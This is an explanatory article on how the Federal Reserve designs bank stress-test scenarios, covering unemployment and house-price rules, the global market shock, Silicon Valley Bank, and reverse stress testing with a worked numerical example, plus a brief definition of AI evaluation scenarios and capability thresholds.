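# Scenario design in bank stress testing and its lessons for AI evaluation

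## What a bank stress test scenario contains

A bank stress test estimates how a bank's capital would change in a specified hypothetical crisis. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, runs one every year on the country's largest banks. Its staff write a description of a hypothetical deep recession, called the scenario. They run the scenario through models of each bank's loans, securities and income to calculate how much capital the bank would have left. Some researchers now propose writing scenarios for AI safety tests in a similar way.

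### Capital and the 2009 test

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that it does not have to pay back. It consists of the money shareholders put in plus the profits the bank has kept. Deposits and debt make up most of the rest of the funding. When borrowers default, the loss comes out of capital first, so a bank with more capital can lose more before its depositors and lenders are in danger. Supervisors track this with the capital ratio, which is a bank's loss-absorbing equity divided by its risk-weighted assets. Risk weighting counts safer assets at less than their face value. Under the standard rules, a US Treasury bond counts as zero and an ordinary business loan counts in full. A bank with $12 billion of equity and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 12 percent. If it loses $5 billion, the ratio drops to about 7 percent.

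A bank's current capital ratio is a poor guide to its ratio a year later. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing* (2013), investors in the 2007–2009 crisis lost confidence in banks whose ratios were still above the legal minimum because they believed those ratios were out of date. This threatened the banks' access to funding. A stress test estimates what the ratio would become under the scenario.

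Supervisors ran the first such test, the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP), in early 2009 on the 19 largest US bank holding companies. They found that ten of them needed about $75 billion more capital in total. Publishing that result during a panic could have started a run on the weaker banks, but the Treasury had promised beforehand to supply capital to any of the 19 that could not raise it privately. Nine of the ten covered their shortfalls without new public money, and the tenth, the car lender GMAC, took capital from the Treasury.

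Congress made the exercise permanent in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which told the Fed to test every bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets each year and to publish a summary of the results. (Congress has since raised that threshold.) Since 2020 the results have also fed a number called the stress capital buffer:

**Stress capital buffer = the larger of 2.5% and [(starting capital ratio − lowest projected capital ratio) + (four quarters of planned common dividends ÷ risk-weighted assets)]**

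The buffer is added to a 4.5 percent minimum, and the largest banks also face a surcharge, according to Particle.news' *Fed Sets Final Bank-by-Bank Capital Requirements Effective Oct. 1*. *Fed Finds Large Banks Can Manage "Severely Adverse Stress"* reports that the combined capital ratio of the 32 banks in the 2026 test fell from 12.8 percent to a low of 11.2 percent. If a single bank had the same 1.6-point fall and planned dividends worth 0.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets, the two would add up to 2.1 percent. This is below the 2.5 percent floor, so its buffer would be 2.5 percent and it would have to hold 7 percent before any surcharge. A bank that falls short of its requirement faces limits on shareholder payouts and executive bonuses, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*.

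The 2026 results will not change any bank's capital buffer. In February, the Federal Reserve Board (2026) voted to keep the existing buffers until 2027 so that the public could first comment on its models. Under rules from September 2026, it will average two years of results, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). In an ordinary year, though, a harsher scenario generally means a larger projected fall in capital and less money for shareholders, so banks have a direct interest in how the Fed writes the scenario.

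### Three scenarios, later two

Dodd-Frank called for at least three sets of conditions. Under the Fed's rules, the baseline scenario reflects the consensus view of the economic outlook, the adverse scenario is worse than the baseline, and the severely adverse scenario is worse than the adverse. The rules don't specify how much worse. The Fed settled that in its policy statement, which tied the severely adverse scenario to conditions in US recessions since the Second World War.

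The baseline is used for comparison. If a bank's capital falls by three points in the recession and by one point in the baseline, the recession accounts for only about two of the three points.

The adverse scenario never had as clear a purpose as the other two. In 2013, the Federal Reserve Board listed several ways to design it: as a half-strength version of the severely adverse scenario, as a replay of an episode such as the stagflation of 1974, or as a way to include risks that would have made the severely adverse scenario implausibly harsh. The Board acknowledged that the half-strength version might not tell supervisors much. Congress dropped the requirement for an adverse scenario in 2018, and the Fed stopped writing one soon after, saying it had added little to the other two. Supervisors then no longer had a regular way to try out an unusual risk, such as an oil price spike, without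 building it into the main test.

None of these scenarios is a forecast. Even the baseline, which the Fed assembles from outside forecasts, may differ from what its own policymakers expect. Critics can fairly fault a scenario for being too mild or for missing the kind of loss that banks went on to suffer, but not merely because a recession unfolded quite differently.

### Variables and quarters

A macroeconomic scenario is, physically, a table of numbers. The one behind the 2013 statement had 16 variables for the United States:

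- six for activity and prices (real and nominal GDP growth, real and nominal growth in disposable income, unemployment, consumer price inflation);
- four for asset markets (house prices, commercial property prices, share prices, stock market volatility);
- six interest rates, from the three-month Treasury bill to the 30-year mortgage.

The scenario also had three variables (GDP growth, inflation and the dollar exchange rate) for each of four foreign economies: the euro area, the United Kingdom, Japan and developing Asia. That made 28 variables in total, and the 2026 scenario has the same ones. Each variable has a value for every quarter over at least 13 quarters, which makes at least 364 values. The Fed projects capital over nine of those quarters. It uses the remaining four to estimate the reserves needed at the end of the test for loans that are about to go bad.

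Each variable affects a bank's income or losses. Higher unemployment leads to more unpaid credit card debt. Lower house prices reduce what a lender recovers from a foreclosed home. A fall in interest rates reduces what a bank earns on new loans but raises the value of the bonds it already owns.

Twenty-eight variables are far fewer than a bank needs. One company told the Fed that it had to forecast hundreds more to run its own version of the test. A regional lender may want unemployment by state and house prices by city. The Fed leaves banks to estimate these in a way that fits the national figures.

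### The global market shock

Loans go bad over months and years. A trading position can lose its value in a week, and the bank must book the loss at once, because it carries the position at market price. For banks with large trading businesses the Fed therefore adds a separate component, the global market shock, a set of instantaneous price moves. Eight of the 32 banks faced it in 2026. The losses land in the first quarter and weigh on the bank's capital ratio for the rest of the test. (Those eight, and two large custody banks, must also assume that their biggest trading counterparty defaults.)

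The shock is instantaneous. In early versions, the Fed assumed that price moves that took six months in late 2008 happened all at once. It now uses about one month's worth of price moves for assets that are easy to sell, such as government bonds, and three months' worth for assets that are hard to sell.

For the 2012 and 2013 tests, the Fed sent each trading bank more than 35,000 risk-factor moves, far more than the 28 variables. They covered minor currencies, natural gas for delivery on different dates, and mortgage securities by year of issue, among other things. Most of the moves were taken from the second half of 2008. The Fed widened credit spreads on European governments and banks beyond their 2008 moves, because actual spreads had exceeded their 2008 levels in 2011.

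Market shocks are hard to rank from mild to severe. When a currency falls, a bank that holds it loses money, but a bank that has bet against it gains. Some banks also own hedges that pay out only in extreme conditions, so a bigger shock can cost them less. The Fed considered writing a separate shock for each bank, aimed at its known weak spots, but decided against this for the official test because banks' results would no longer be comparable. It changes the common shock from year to year, partly so that banks cannot arrange their portfolios around it.

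### Numbers and narrative

Along with the numbers, the Fed publishes a scenario narrative, a written account of what happens in the scenario and why.

In 2009 and 2011, the Fed described the market shock to trading banks instead of giving them a table. It told them to apply the market moves of the second half of 2008, and in some areas let them use their own experience of those months. Although all the banks had been through the same period and it was well documented, they chose shocks that differed significantly in severity and applied them in different ways. Supervisors comparing two banks' losses could not tell whether one bank was safer or had just chosen milder shocks. The Fed introduced the 35,000 risk factors to address this, and the Federal Reserve Board reported that they made the exercise more consistent.

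Numbers alone can also leave out information a bank needs to estimate its losses. The price of oil, for instance, is not among the 28 variables. Two recessions could have the same path of unemployment even if one began when households stopped spending and the other began with an oil embargo. Oil prices would fall in the first and rise in the second, so a bank that lends to drilling companies would lose far more in the first. The table of variables might not show which recession the scenario describes, but a sentence of narrative would.

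Banks and other commenters raised this problem when the Fed consulted on its statement. One wrote that without a fuller narrative, companies would fill in the missing variables using inconsistent assumptions. Others asked whether the foreign recessions were part of one global slump or separate local troubles. The Fed agreed to expand the narrative, which since then has been meant to describe the economic situation behind the scenario, the reasons for any unusual features, and the general direction and intensity of some variables missing from the table. The Fed left out figures for these variables because it thought a large bank should be able to translate a scenario into its own risks, and it did not want to weaken the incentive to build good internal models.

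The evidence for including numbers is stronger than the evidence for a longer narrative. The Fed saw banks' results diverge when it left out the numbers, whereas the case for a longer narrative rested on comments from a few of its seven commenters. A narrative also helps the people who write the scenario. Price moves copied from 2008 are consistent with each other because they happened together. When the writers invent moves instead, as the Fed said it increasingly would, they need an account of events to check thousands of them against.

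### The 2026 scenario

The Federal Reserve Board published the final version of the scenario in February 2026, in *2026 Stress Test Scenarios*. It begins when investors abruptly lose their appetite for risk. The prices of shares and other risky assets plunge, and for a time some markets barely function. Households cut their spending, companies cut jobs and investment, and property prices collapse. The recession is global, and recovery is slow.

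| | End of 2025 | Baseline | Severely adverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 4.5% | peaks at 4.6%, ends at 4.2% | 10% in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Real GDP | – | grows about 2% a year from 2027 | down 4.6% by the second quarter of 2027 |
| Inflation | 2.8% | eases to 2.2% | 1% in late 2026 |
| Three-month Treasury rate | 3.7% | about 3.1% | 0.1% from the second quarter of 2026 |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | 4.1% | about 4.1% | 2.3% by late 2026 |
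| Share prices | – | up 4–5% a year | down 58% by the third quarter of 2026 |
| House prices | – | rise gradually | down 30% by late 2027 |
| Commercial property prices | – | up 4–5% a year | down 39% by late 2027 |

Abroad, GDP falls 6 to 7 percent in the euro area, the United Kingdom and Japan, and growth in developing Asia slows sharply. Some figures still cited come from the October 2025 proposal, which used data only up to August 2025. The Fed later updated the starting values and the paths that depend on them, but kept the story and the general severity.

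In the market shock that accompanied this recession scenario, traders come to expect persistently high inflation together with a global slump, much as in the oil crisis of the 1970s. Shares fall and credit spreads widen in both scenarios. But in the shock, Treasury yields rise at every maturity, whereas they fall in the recession, and oil, gas and gold prices go up. The dollar gains against the yen in the shock but slips slightly against it in the recession.

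The Fed had allowed for such mismatches in 2013, when it described the shock as an add-on that need not agree in direction with the main scenario and compared the pair to a panic followed by a slump. That comparison works well enough for share prices and jobs, but it is harder to apply when investors fear lasting inflation just as inflation starts to fall towards 1 percent. In effect, a trading bank in 2026 added together losses from two different crises. This has some merit as a test of capital, because a bank positioned for rates to move one way would face the opposite move somewhere in the exercise. Wolak (2026), in *Fed annual stress test finds banks resilient in severe recession scenario*, reports that all 32 banks still stayed above their minimums, with combined projected losses of $708 billion.

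### Two terms from AI testing

An AI evaluation scenario specifies the situation in which an AI system is tested: who is using it, for what task, with which tools and safeguards, and what is at stake. For example, a moderately skilled intruder might use a model with command-line access to break into a copy of a company's network. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop.

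## How the Federal Reserve sets the severity

The 10 percent unemployment peak in the 2026 scenario comes from a rule that the Fed published in 2013 and still uses. Staff choose past recessions as a model, set the path of unemployment, fit the other variables around it, and add current risks that past recessions don't reflect. The Fed has since written rules for more of the variables, which makes the scenario easier to predict. Banks and their critics disagree about whether this improves the test.

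### Past recessions as the model

The Fed calls its method the recession approach. Staff either recreate a particular US recession since the Second World War or build a typical one. In 2013 the Federal Reserve Board sorted nine recessions by depth:

| Recession | Class | Length in quarters | Change in real GDP | Total rise in unemployment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | Severe | 4 | −3.6% | 3.2 |
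| 1960–61 | Moderate | 4 | −1.0% | 1.8 |
| 1969–70 | Moderate | 5 | −0.2% | 2.4 |
| 1973–75 | Severe | 6 | −3.1% | 4.1 |
| 1980 | Moderate | 3 | −2.2% | 1.4 |
| 1981–82 | Severe | 6 | −2.8% | 3.3 |
| 1990–91 | Mild | 3 | −1.3% | 1.9 |
| 2001 | Mild | 4 | +0.2% | 2.0 |
| 2007–09 | Severe | 7 | −4.3% | 5.1 |

The last column includes any further rise after the recession ended. Staff set the unemployment rate first because the Board considers it the best single summary of a bad economy. GDP is less suitable because the size of its fall depends partly on the economy's potential growth rate.

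The Fed took the numbers in its unemployment rule from the four severe recessions. Unemployment rose by 3.2 to 5.1 percentage points in those recessions, which the Fed rounded to a range of 3 to 5. It allows six to eight quarters for the rise, based on how long severe recessions last and how long unemployment keeps climbing afterwards. In the three most recent of these recessions, unemployment reached about 10 percent on average.

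Four recessions are a small sample. In the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), a proposal to revise the framework, staff counted a fifth, the Covid-19 recession, as severe but left it out of the stated range. Unemployment averaged about 13 percent in the second quarter of 2020.

### The unemployment rule

**Peak unemployment = the larger of 10% and (starting rate + 3 to 5 points)**

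If unemployment starts at 4 percent, as it might late in a boom, a typical 4-point rise would take it only to 8 percent. The 10 percent floor therefore applies, and the rise becomes 6 points. If unemployment starts at 8 percent, a rise of 3 to 5 points takes it to a peak between 11 and 13 percent, which is already above the floor.

The Fed designed the rule this way to limit procyclicality, the tendency of a requirement to loosen in booms and tighten in slumps. Banks lose little money in a boom, and lending looks safer than it is. If the test were easy then, banks could pay out capital shortly before they needed it. If the test became much harder in a slump, banks would have a reason to cut lending just as the economy weakened. Two simpler rules would each go wrong at one end of the cycle:

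| Starting rate | Always add 4 points | Always go to 10% | The Fed's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8% (up 4) | 10% (up 6) | 10% (up 6) |
| 8% | 12% (up 4) | 10% (up 2) | 11–13% (up 3 to 5) |
| 10% | 14% (up 4) | 10% (no rise) | 13–15% (up 3 to 5) |

A scenario that always raises the unemployment rate by 4 percentage points is too mild in a boom. Always raising the rate to 10 percent works in a boom, but the scenario contains no further deterioration if unemployment is already at 10 percent. The Board considered using a fixed level in 2013 and rejected it for that reason.

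The combined rule still produces a higher peak in a slump than in a boom, even though the rise is smaller. The Board therefore said it would choose from the low end of the range early in a recovery and from the high end after a long expansion. It aimed only to avoid making the economic cycle worse, not to use the test to counteract it.

In the 2026 scenario, unemployment starts at 4.5 percent. The range alone would have produced a peak of 7.5 to 9.5 percent, so the floor applied. Unemployment rises 5.5 points to a peak of 10 percent in the seventh quarter, according to the Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026). This follows the rule, but the rise is bigger than in any of the nine recessions in the table. The Board said in 2013 that even the top of its range would be consistent with past severe recessions, which is true, but the floor can require a larger rise.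 The floor hardly mattered when the Board adopted it, because unemployment was then about 7 percent.

Several commenters later complained that the method led to implausible scenarios, harsher than any post-war recession. The Federal Reserve Board replied in its *Amendments to Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing* (2019) that scenarios were supposed to become more severe as the economy improved. The 2009 test is a good precedent for going beyond the historical record. Supervisors assumed that unemployment would peak at 8.9 percent, well above the level in most post-war recessions. According to the Federal Reserve, actual unemployment was already 8.5 percent that March and reached 10 percent in October.

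### The other variables and salient risks

Staff derive the other variables from economic models, past recessions and their own judgment. Models work reasonably well for GDP, inflation and short-term interest rates, which have fairly stable relationships with unemployment. House prices are harder to model because they fell in some recessions but not in others. Averaging over all recessions would understate the housing risk, so the Federal Reserve Board said it might give more weight to recessions in which prices fell. It took a similar view of foreign economies, which do not always slump when the United States does.

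The last step is to add salient risks, which are current dangers that a scenario based on past recessions would miss. If share prices look unusually high, for example, staff can make them fall further than they would in a typical severe recession. They change only the variables that the risk affects, not the general depth of the recession. Because booms hide weaknesses, the Board said that in a long expansion it would lean towards including risks even when it was unsure how much they mattered.

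According to the Federal Reserve, salient risks in the early years included an oil price shock, a severe recession in the euro area and a hard landing in China. One commenter wanted the Fed to also consider a war with North Korea, a collapse of the Bitcoin market or large losses from trader misconduct. No rule determines which of these belongs in a scenario. Choosing these risks is the least predictable part of the method and the most likely to catch a new risk.

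### Why the Fed did not choose a probability

The Fed could instead have decided how unlikely the scenario should be. Staff would forecast the economy with a large model, estimate the spread of possible outcomes, and pick one from the worst 5 percent or 1 percent. Severity would then, in principle, mean the same thing every year.

The Federal Reserve Board rejected the percentile approach in 2013. It found the choice between 5 percent and 1 percent difficult, because people usually describe a downturn by how high unemployment goes rather than by its distance from a forecast. A percentile also doesn't guarantee a recession of a chosen depth, as the recession approach does. Finally, the estimated odds depend on the model. This objection is the most serious, because a model fitted to a long calm period can make a deep recession look almost impossible.

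One commenter still preferred a fixed percentile and argued that careful calibration and supervisors' judgment could overcome the drawbacks. Another, from the industry, objected to letting severity depend on the state of the economy because banks' capital requirements would then fluctuate with it. The Board kept its approach and in 2025 repeated its reasons against using probabilities. No commenter addressed the market shock or the decision not to tailor it to each bank.

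### From judgment to formulas

In 2019 the Federal Reserve clarified that it might raise unemployment in its stress scenario by less than 4 points when the actual rate was already high, the job market was recovering and banks were already booking their loan losses. Otherwise, a bank could have to hold capital against losses it had already largely taken.

The Federal Reserve also adopted a formula for house prices based on their ratio to disposable income per person. In the scenario, this ratio falls by 25 percent or to its early-2012 low, whichever is the larger drop. If the 2012 low were 100, a ratio of 150 would fall by a third, to 100. A ratio of 110 would need to fall only 9 percent to reach 100, so the 25 percent minimum would apply and take it to 82.5. As with unemployment, the rule combines a minimum change with a level the scenario must reach. One commenter warned that the rule could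 still impose a steep decline just after a housing slump.

The 2025 proposal extended this treatment to share prices, commercial property, bond yields and several other variables. For each one the Federal Reserve proposed a guide that sets the peak or trough, its timing and the path towards it. Unemployment follows a curve that rises quickly and then flattens:

**Unemployment in quarter t = start + (peak − start) × [2t/T − (t/T)²], where T is the quarter of the peak**

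With the 2026 figures, this gives about 6.0 percent after one quarter and 7.2 percent after two, by which point nearly half of the total rise has occurred. A fast start makes the test harder because banks have less time to adjust.

In the scenario, share prices fall by 50 percent, plus half of any percentage rise over the previous year, up to an extra 10 percentage points. If prices fell over that year, the same formula makes the drop smaller. The 58 percent fall in the 2026 scenario therefore corresponds to a 16 percent rise in the year before. One commenter objected that the guide allows a fall of 60 percent, far more than in the 2007–2009 crisis. The Federal Reserve puts that earlier fall at 48 percent and says a forward-looking scenario may exceed it when share prices are high.

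The Fed based the guides on three principles: scenarios should be severe enough, be credible, and not add to procyclicality. On severity, it cites research on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two mortgage companies that the government rescued in 2008. Their regulator's stress test contributed to their failure. Credibility matters most in a crisis, when investors will disregard good results from a test they think was too easy. A completely fixed formula would be predictable but would violate at least one of these principles in some years, so most of the guides give a range or adjust to current conditions.

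For 2026, the Fed set the variables in the upper third of their ranges. It acknowledged that setting many variables at a similar severity puts less emphasis on salient risks, but defended the approach as a way to keep scenarios stable from year to year.

### The final rules of September 2026

The Board adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, as Campbell reported. They largely match the 2025 proposals, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The Fed will ask for public comment every year on the scenarios, and on any major changes to its models. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks instead of one, and the larger loss will count.

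The two-year averaging of results will begin in 2028. The Fed chose that date so that the average would include only results from models on which the public had commented. It expects the whole package to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half, with little effect on their overall level.

Averaging alone could explain a reduction of that size. If a bank's results vary randomly around a stable level, averaging two years halves the typical change from one year to the next. But averaging also halves the first-year effect of a real increase in risk. If a bank's projected capital loss rises from 3 points to 5 because it has made riskier loans, the average is only 4 in the first year.

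Governor Michael Barr, who cast the dissenting vote, warned that the changes would considerably weaken the test and the banks' resilience. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, argued that the Fed should stop using the test to set capital and instead use it flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Banking groups, which had sued the Fed in December 2024 for more say in the test, welcomed the rules.

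### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 because of a kind of loss that the recession approach tends to leave out. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. In the Fed's 2022 scenario, a deep recession kept short-term rates near zero and pushed long-term yields down. Inflation surged instead, and the Fed raised its main interest rate above 4 percent by the end of that year. The bank announced a loss of about $1.8 billion on bond sales, depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed it the day after that.

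The bank had grown too recently to be part of the 2022 test. It was vulnerable to rising yields, but yields fell in the Fed's severe scenario, which would have raised the value of the bonds that ruined it. Raising the unemployment peak would not have exposed the problem, because yields usually fall further in a deeper recession.

The Federal Reserve Board noted in 2013 that some past recessions had come with very high interest rates, and it listed the inflation of 1977–1979 as a possible model for the adverse scenario. It later dropped the adverse scenario. The 2025 proposal moved the main scenario further from such cases by adopting a story that most resembles the 2007–2009 crisis. The market shock can include rising yields, as it did in 2026, but Silicon Valley Bank's trading business was too small for the shock to apply.

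The run on deposits was outside the test as well. The Fed examines funding separately, although commenters had asked it to include funding stress in the scenarios. In 2019 it postponed a plan to add the cost of short-term wholesale funding. The plan would have covered only part of the problem, because Silicon Valley Bank relied mainly on large uninsured deposits.

### Predictable results and the case for more scenarios

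*Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala, 2015) found that banks' projected losses in the 2013 and 2014 tests were almost perfectly correlated. Results from different scenarios in the 2014 test were also highly correlated, and the paper suggested that more varied scenarios would produce more information. These findings suggest that supervisors learn little from repeating much the same recession. They do not prove that banks were gaming the test, since a bank's loans change slowly and similar recessions should produce similar losses.

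*Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that banks' combined capital fell in the June 2026 results by the smallest amount since the Fed overhauled the test in 2020. Yet the scenario included a record rise in unemployment by the standards of the 2013 table, and share prices fell by more than half. Banks may have become stronger, and they may also have come to hold assets that do well in a familiar kind of recession. The Fed had also planned changes to its models for that year, which could have affected the results. The total fall in capital cannot show how much each of these contributed.

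The Fed accepts that no single scenario can cover every danger, so it makes its one scenario severe enough that banks will also have the capital to survive other crises with losses of a similar size. This works for a bank that would lose roughly as much in another crisis as in the Fed's scenario, but not for one that gains in the Fed's recession and loses heavily when rates rise. A second scenario with high inflation would test such a bank directly. The Fed would need to turn two results into one capital requirement, which it could do by counting the larger loss, as its new rule for the market shocks already does.

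### Public comment and gaming

Supporters of disclosure point out that the test sets binding capital requirements. One commenter told the Fed that its models and scenarios therefore have the force of law, and that the public must have a chance to challenge them. Disclosure also helps catch mistakes. When the Fed published its economic model, a commenter noticed a plus sign in one equation that should have been a minus. The Fed corrected the document and said the model it actually ran had the right sign. Another comment, about an unexplained gap between the model and the published fall in GDP, led the Fed to release more detail.

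Opponents worry that banks will use what they learn to lower their capital requirements without lowering their risk. If yields fall in every scenario, for example, long-term bonds will look safer in the test than they are. One commenter warned that predictable scenarios would be easier to game and would give the public "false comfort". Another objected to letting banks influence the severity of their own test. The Federal Reserve concedes that banks may adjust their portfolios to reduce their requirements, perhaps without an equal reduction in risk, but expects severe scenarios to still test those portfolios adequately.

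The Fed used to publish each scenario after 31 December, when it takes its snapshot of banks' balance sheets. It published the proposed 2026 scenario on 24 October 2025, which gave banks more than two months to rearrange their holdings before the snapshot. The 2025 proposal would move the snapshot to 30 September. If the Fed kept publishing its proposed scenarios in October, banks would again see them too late to react.

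Taking the snapshot earlier does not stop banks from studying the guides years in advance. The Fed could keep most of the benefits of outside scrutiny by publishing its models and its general rules for severity, while still varying the type of crisis enough that no single portfolio does well every year.

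## Reverse stress testing, which works back from failure

In a reverse stress test, a bank starts with its own failure and looks for circumstances that would cause it, whereas the Fed starts with a scenario and estimates the resulting loss of capital. If staff at Silicon Valley Bank had asked what could close the bank, they would probably have identified the two dangers missing from the Fed's scenario, rising interest rates and a run by uninsured depositors.

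### From failure back to causes

The bank defines failure, finds circumstances that would produce it, judges how plausible they are, and acts on the plausible ones.

A bank can fail long before its capital is gone. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, defines failure as the point at which the market loses confidence in a bank and it can no longer do business. Its guidance, *Reverse stress testing* (2015), gives the examples of trading partners who refuse to deal with the bank and shareholders who refuse to put in new money. A bank with a capital ratio of 12 percent might therefore decide that it would fail at 6 percent, even though the legal minimum is 4.5 percent.

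Staff then look for ways the bank could lose those 6 points. Often no single event is enough. In guidance published in the Federal Register (2012), US supervisors describe a bank where high unemployment causes loan losses, a market disturbance adds more losses and raises funding costs, and a fraud then causes the bank to fail. The bank might have survived any one of these alone.

Supervisors differ on the third step. The US agencies suggest setting likelihood aside at first, so that managers concentrate on what could "break the bank" and don't dismiss a scenario because someone has given it a tiny, unreliable probability. But a bank cannot prepare for every imaginable disaster, and the agencies also tell banks to start with the threats that have the largest impact or seem most imminent, which requires a rough judgment of likelihood.

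In the last step, the bank might raise capital, sell risky assets, arrange emergency funding or change its business plan. The PRA wants banks to be realistic about how much time managers would have to react. Banks may also use the scenarios as a starting point for their recovery plans.

### What supervisors require

The US Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Stress Testing for Banking Organizations* (2012), known as SR 12-7, applies to banks with more than $10 billion in assets. It includes reverse stress testing among several approaches that banks "should consider using". The guidance is not binding, but examiners may cite a bank's decision to ignore its principles as evidence of unsafe practices.

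The PRA's rule *Reverse Stress Testing* (2015) requires British banks to test their business plans to failure and assess how likely the causes are. If the risk is higher than a bank is willing to accept, the bank must prevent or reduce it. Its senior management or governing body must approve the design and results at least once a year.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, is less strict about reverse stress testing. Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026), in *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, quote its 2009 principles, under which banks "should" determine what scenarios could threaten their viability. The Committee replaced these with *Stress testing principles* (2018). In its current text, *Stress testing* (2026), it says reverse tests "can be useful" for finding a bank's core vulnerabilities. It also accepts that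 banks may need scenarios with no historical precedent, either because a new weakness has appeared or because the data contain no severe crisis.

### The European Central Bank's 2026 exercise

In 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) ran a reverse stress test on geopolitical risk at 110 euro area banks that it supervises directly. According to the ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), each bank had to find a geopolitical crisis that would reduce its capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points. About a fifth of the banks chose a larger reduction.

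The ECB based the target on past crises. Over the past 15 to 20 years, when a European banking sector lost capital in a year, the median fall was about 2.25 to 2.5 points. A loss of 3 points is slightly worse, but a bank that starts at 15 percent would still have 12 percent. The exercise therefore worked back from a severe loss that would still leave most banks some way from failure.

Each bank submitted a scenario with up to five trigger events and explained how those events would affect its profits and losses. It also had to estimate the effect on its liquidity (the cash and easily sold assets it needs to meet withdrawals), list the operational problems that might follow, and say what its managers would do. Banks could assume that interest rates would change, but not that governments would provide new support.

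The ECB's results, published on 31 July, showed that banks could generally design meaningful scenarios suited to their own business (ECB, 2026). About a quarter of the banks included a conflict in the Middle East. Others chose an escalation of the war in Ukraine, disruption of trade between China and the United States, or tension over Taiwan. Some scenarios were ordinary recessions, while others combined a slump with high inflation. They also varied in whether interest rates rose or fell, so the exercise covered kinds of crisis that the Fed's single recession leaves out.

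The size of the shock that produced the 3-point loss varied widely from bank to bank. As the ECB points out, if only an implausibly large shock would produce that loss, the bank may be unusually safe, or its models may understate the effect of shocks. Supervisors have to examine the models to find out which.

The banks' recovery plans were a weak point. Fifty-nine percent would suspend or cut dividends, 40 percent would sell loan portfolios or other assets, and 22 percent would raise new capital. The ECB warned that these measures work less well when many banks try them at once, and that some banks expected ambitious prices in a bad market.

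Several banks also projected little strain on their liquidity despite the large loss of capital. The median liquidity coverage ratio, which compares a bank's liquid assets with the withdrawals expected under stress, fell only from 186 to 163 percent, well above the 100 percent minimum. The ECB noted that capital and funding problems were closely linked in past crises, as they were at Silicon Valley Bank.

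The results will not affect the ECB's capital guidance for banks. Supervisors may still consider weaknesses in a bank's methods in their regular review, which could affect that bank's binding capital requirement. Because each bank wrote its own scenario, the results cannot be used to rank banks by strength, as results from a common scenario can.

### Calculating the most plausible failure

Many different scenarios could cause a given loss. A bank can calculate which is the most plausible if it knows how much capital it loses when each economic variable moves, how much those variables usually move, and how closely they move together.

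Let x be the list of moves away from normal conditions, a the capital lost per unit of each move, and L the loss that counts as failure. S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each variable varies and how the variables move together. Among all moves whose total loss a·x equals L, the one closest to normal conditions is:

**x = S a L ÷ (a′S a), at a distance of L ÷ √(a′S a) standard deviations**

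The distance takes correlation into account, so a rise in unemployment together with a fall in house prices counts as less unusual than the same rise with steady house prices. The term √(a′S a) is the standard deviation of the bank's loss, so the distance is the failure loss measured in standard deviations.

*Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood* (Glasserman, Kang and Kang, 2013) derives this formula for losses that are a linear function of normally distributed variables. In an invented example, the bank starts at 12 percent capital and fails at 6, so L is 6 points. It loses 0.5 points of capital for each extra point of unemployment and 0.1 points for each 1 percent fall in house prices. The standard deviations are 2 points for unemployment and 10 percent for house prices, and the correlation between higher unemployment and falling house prices is 0.5.

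The variances are then 4 and 100, and the covariance is 0.5 × 2 × 10 = 10. The rest is arithmetic:

- S a is 4 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.1 = 3 for unemployment, and 10 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.1 = 15 for house prices.
- a′S a is 0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 15 = 3.
- L ÷ (a′S a) is 6 ÷ 3 = 2, so unemployment rises by 2 × 3 = 6 points and house prices fall by 2 × 15 = 30 percent.
- The distance is 6 ÷ √3, or about 3.5 standard deviations.

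Other combinations cost the bank the same 6 points but lie further from normal conditions:

| Rise in unemployment (points) | Fall in house prices | Distance (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30% | 3.5 |
| 7 | 25% | 3.6 |
| 8 | 20% | 4.0 |
| 12 | none | 6.9 |
| none | 60% | 6.9 |

In the Fed's 2026 scenario, unemployment rises 5.5 points and house prices fall 30 percent. This bank's capital ratio would drop by 5.75 points, and the bank would barely survive. It would pass a forward test, but the reverse test shows how little more stress it would take to make it fail.

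Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, solve the opposite problem by fixing how far from normal a scenario may be and searching for the largest loss within that limit. With a limit of 3 standard deviations, the invented bank's worst case is a loss of 5.2 points, with unemployment up 5.2 points and house prices down 26 percent.

They limit the distance rather than use a region that contains 95 percent of outcomes, because such a region depends on how many risk factors the modeller uses. In one example, two risk managers studied the same bond portfolio, one with 150 risk factors and the other with 310. The second found a maximum loss 1.4 times as large.

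Some researchers use the term reverse stress testing for a different calculation. *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (Sparviero and Viola, 2026) fixes a shock to one type of asset and works out the most likely moves in the others. In the invented example, if unemployment rises 6 points, the most likely fall in house prices is 15 percent, and the bank loses 4.5 points. This method produces a consistent scenario, but it doesn't require the bank to fail in that scenario.

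### Weaknesses of the calculation

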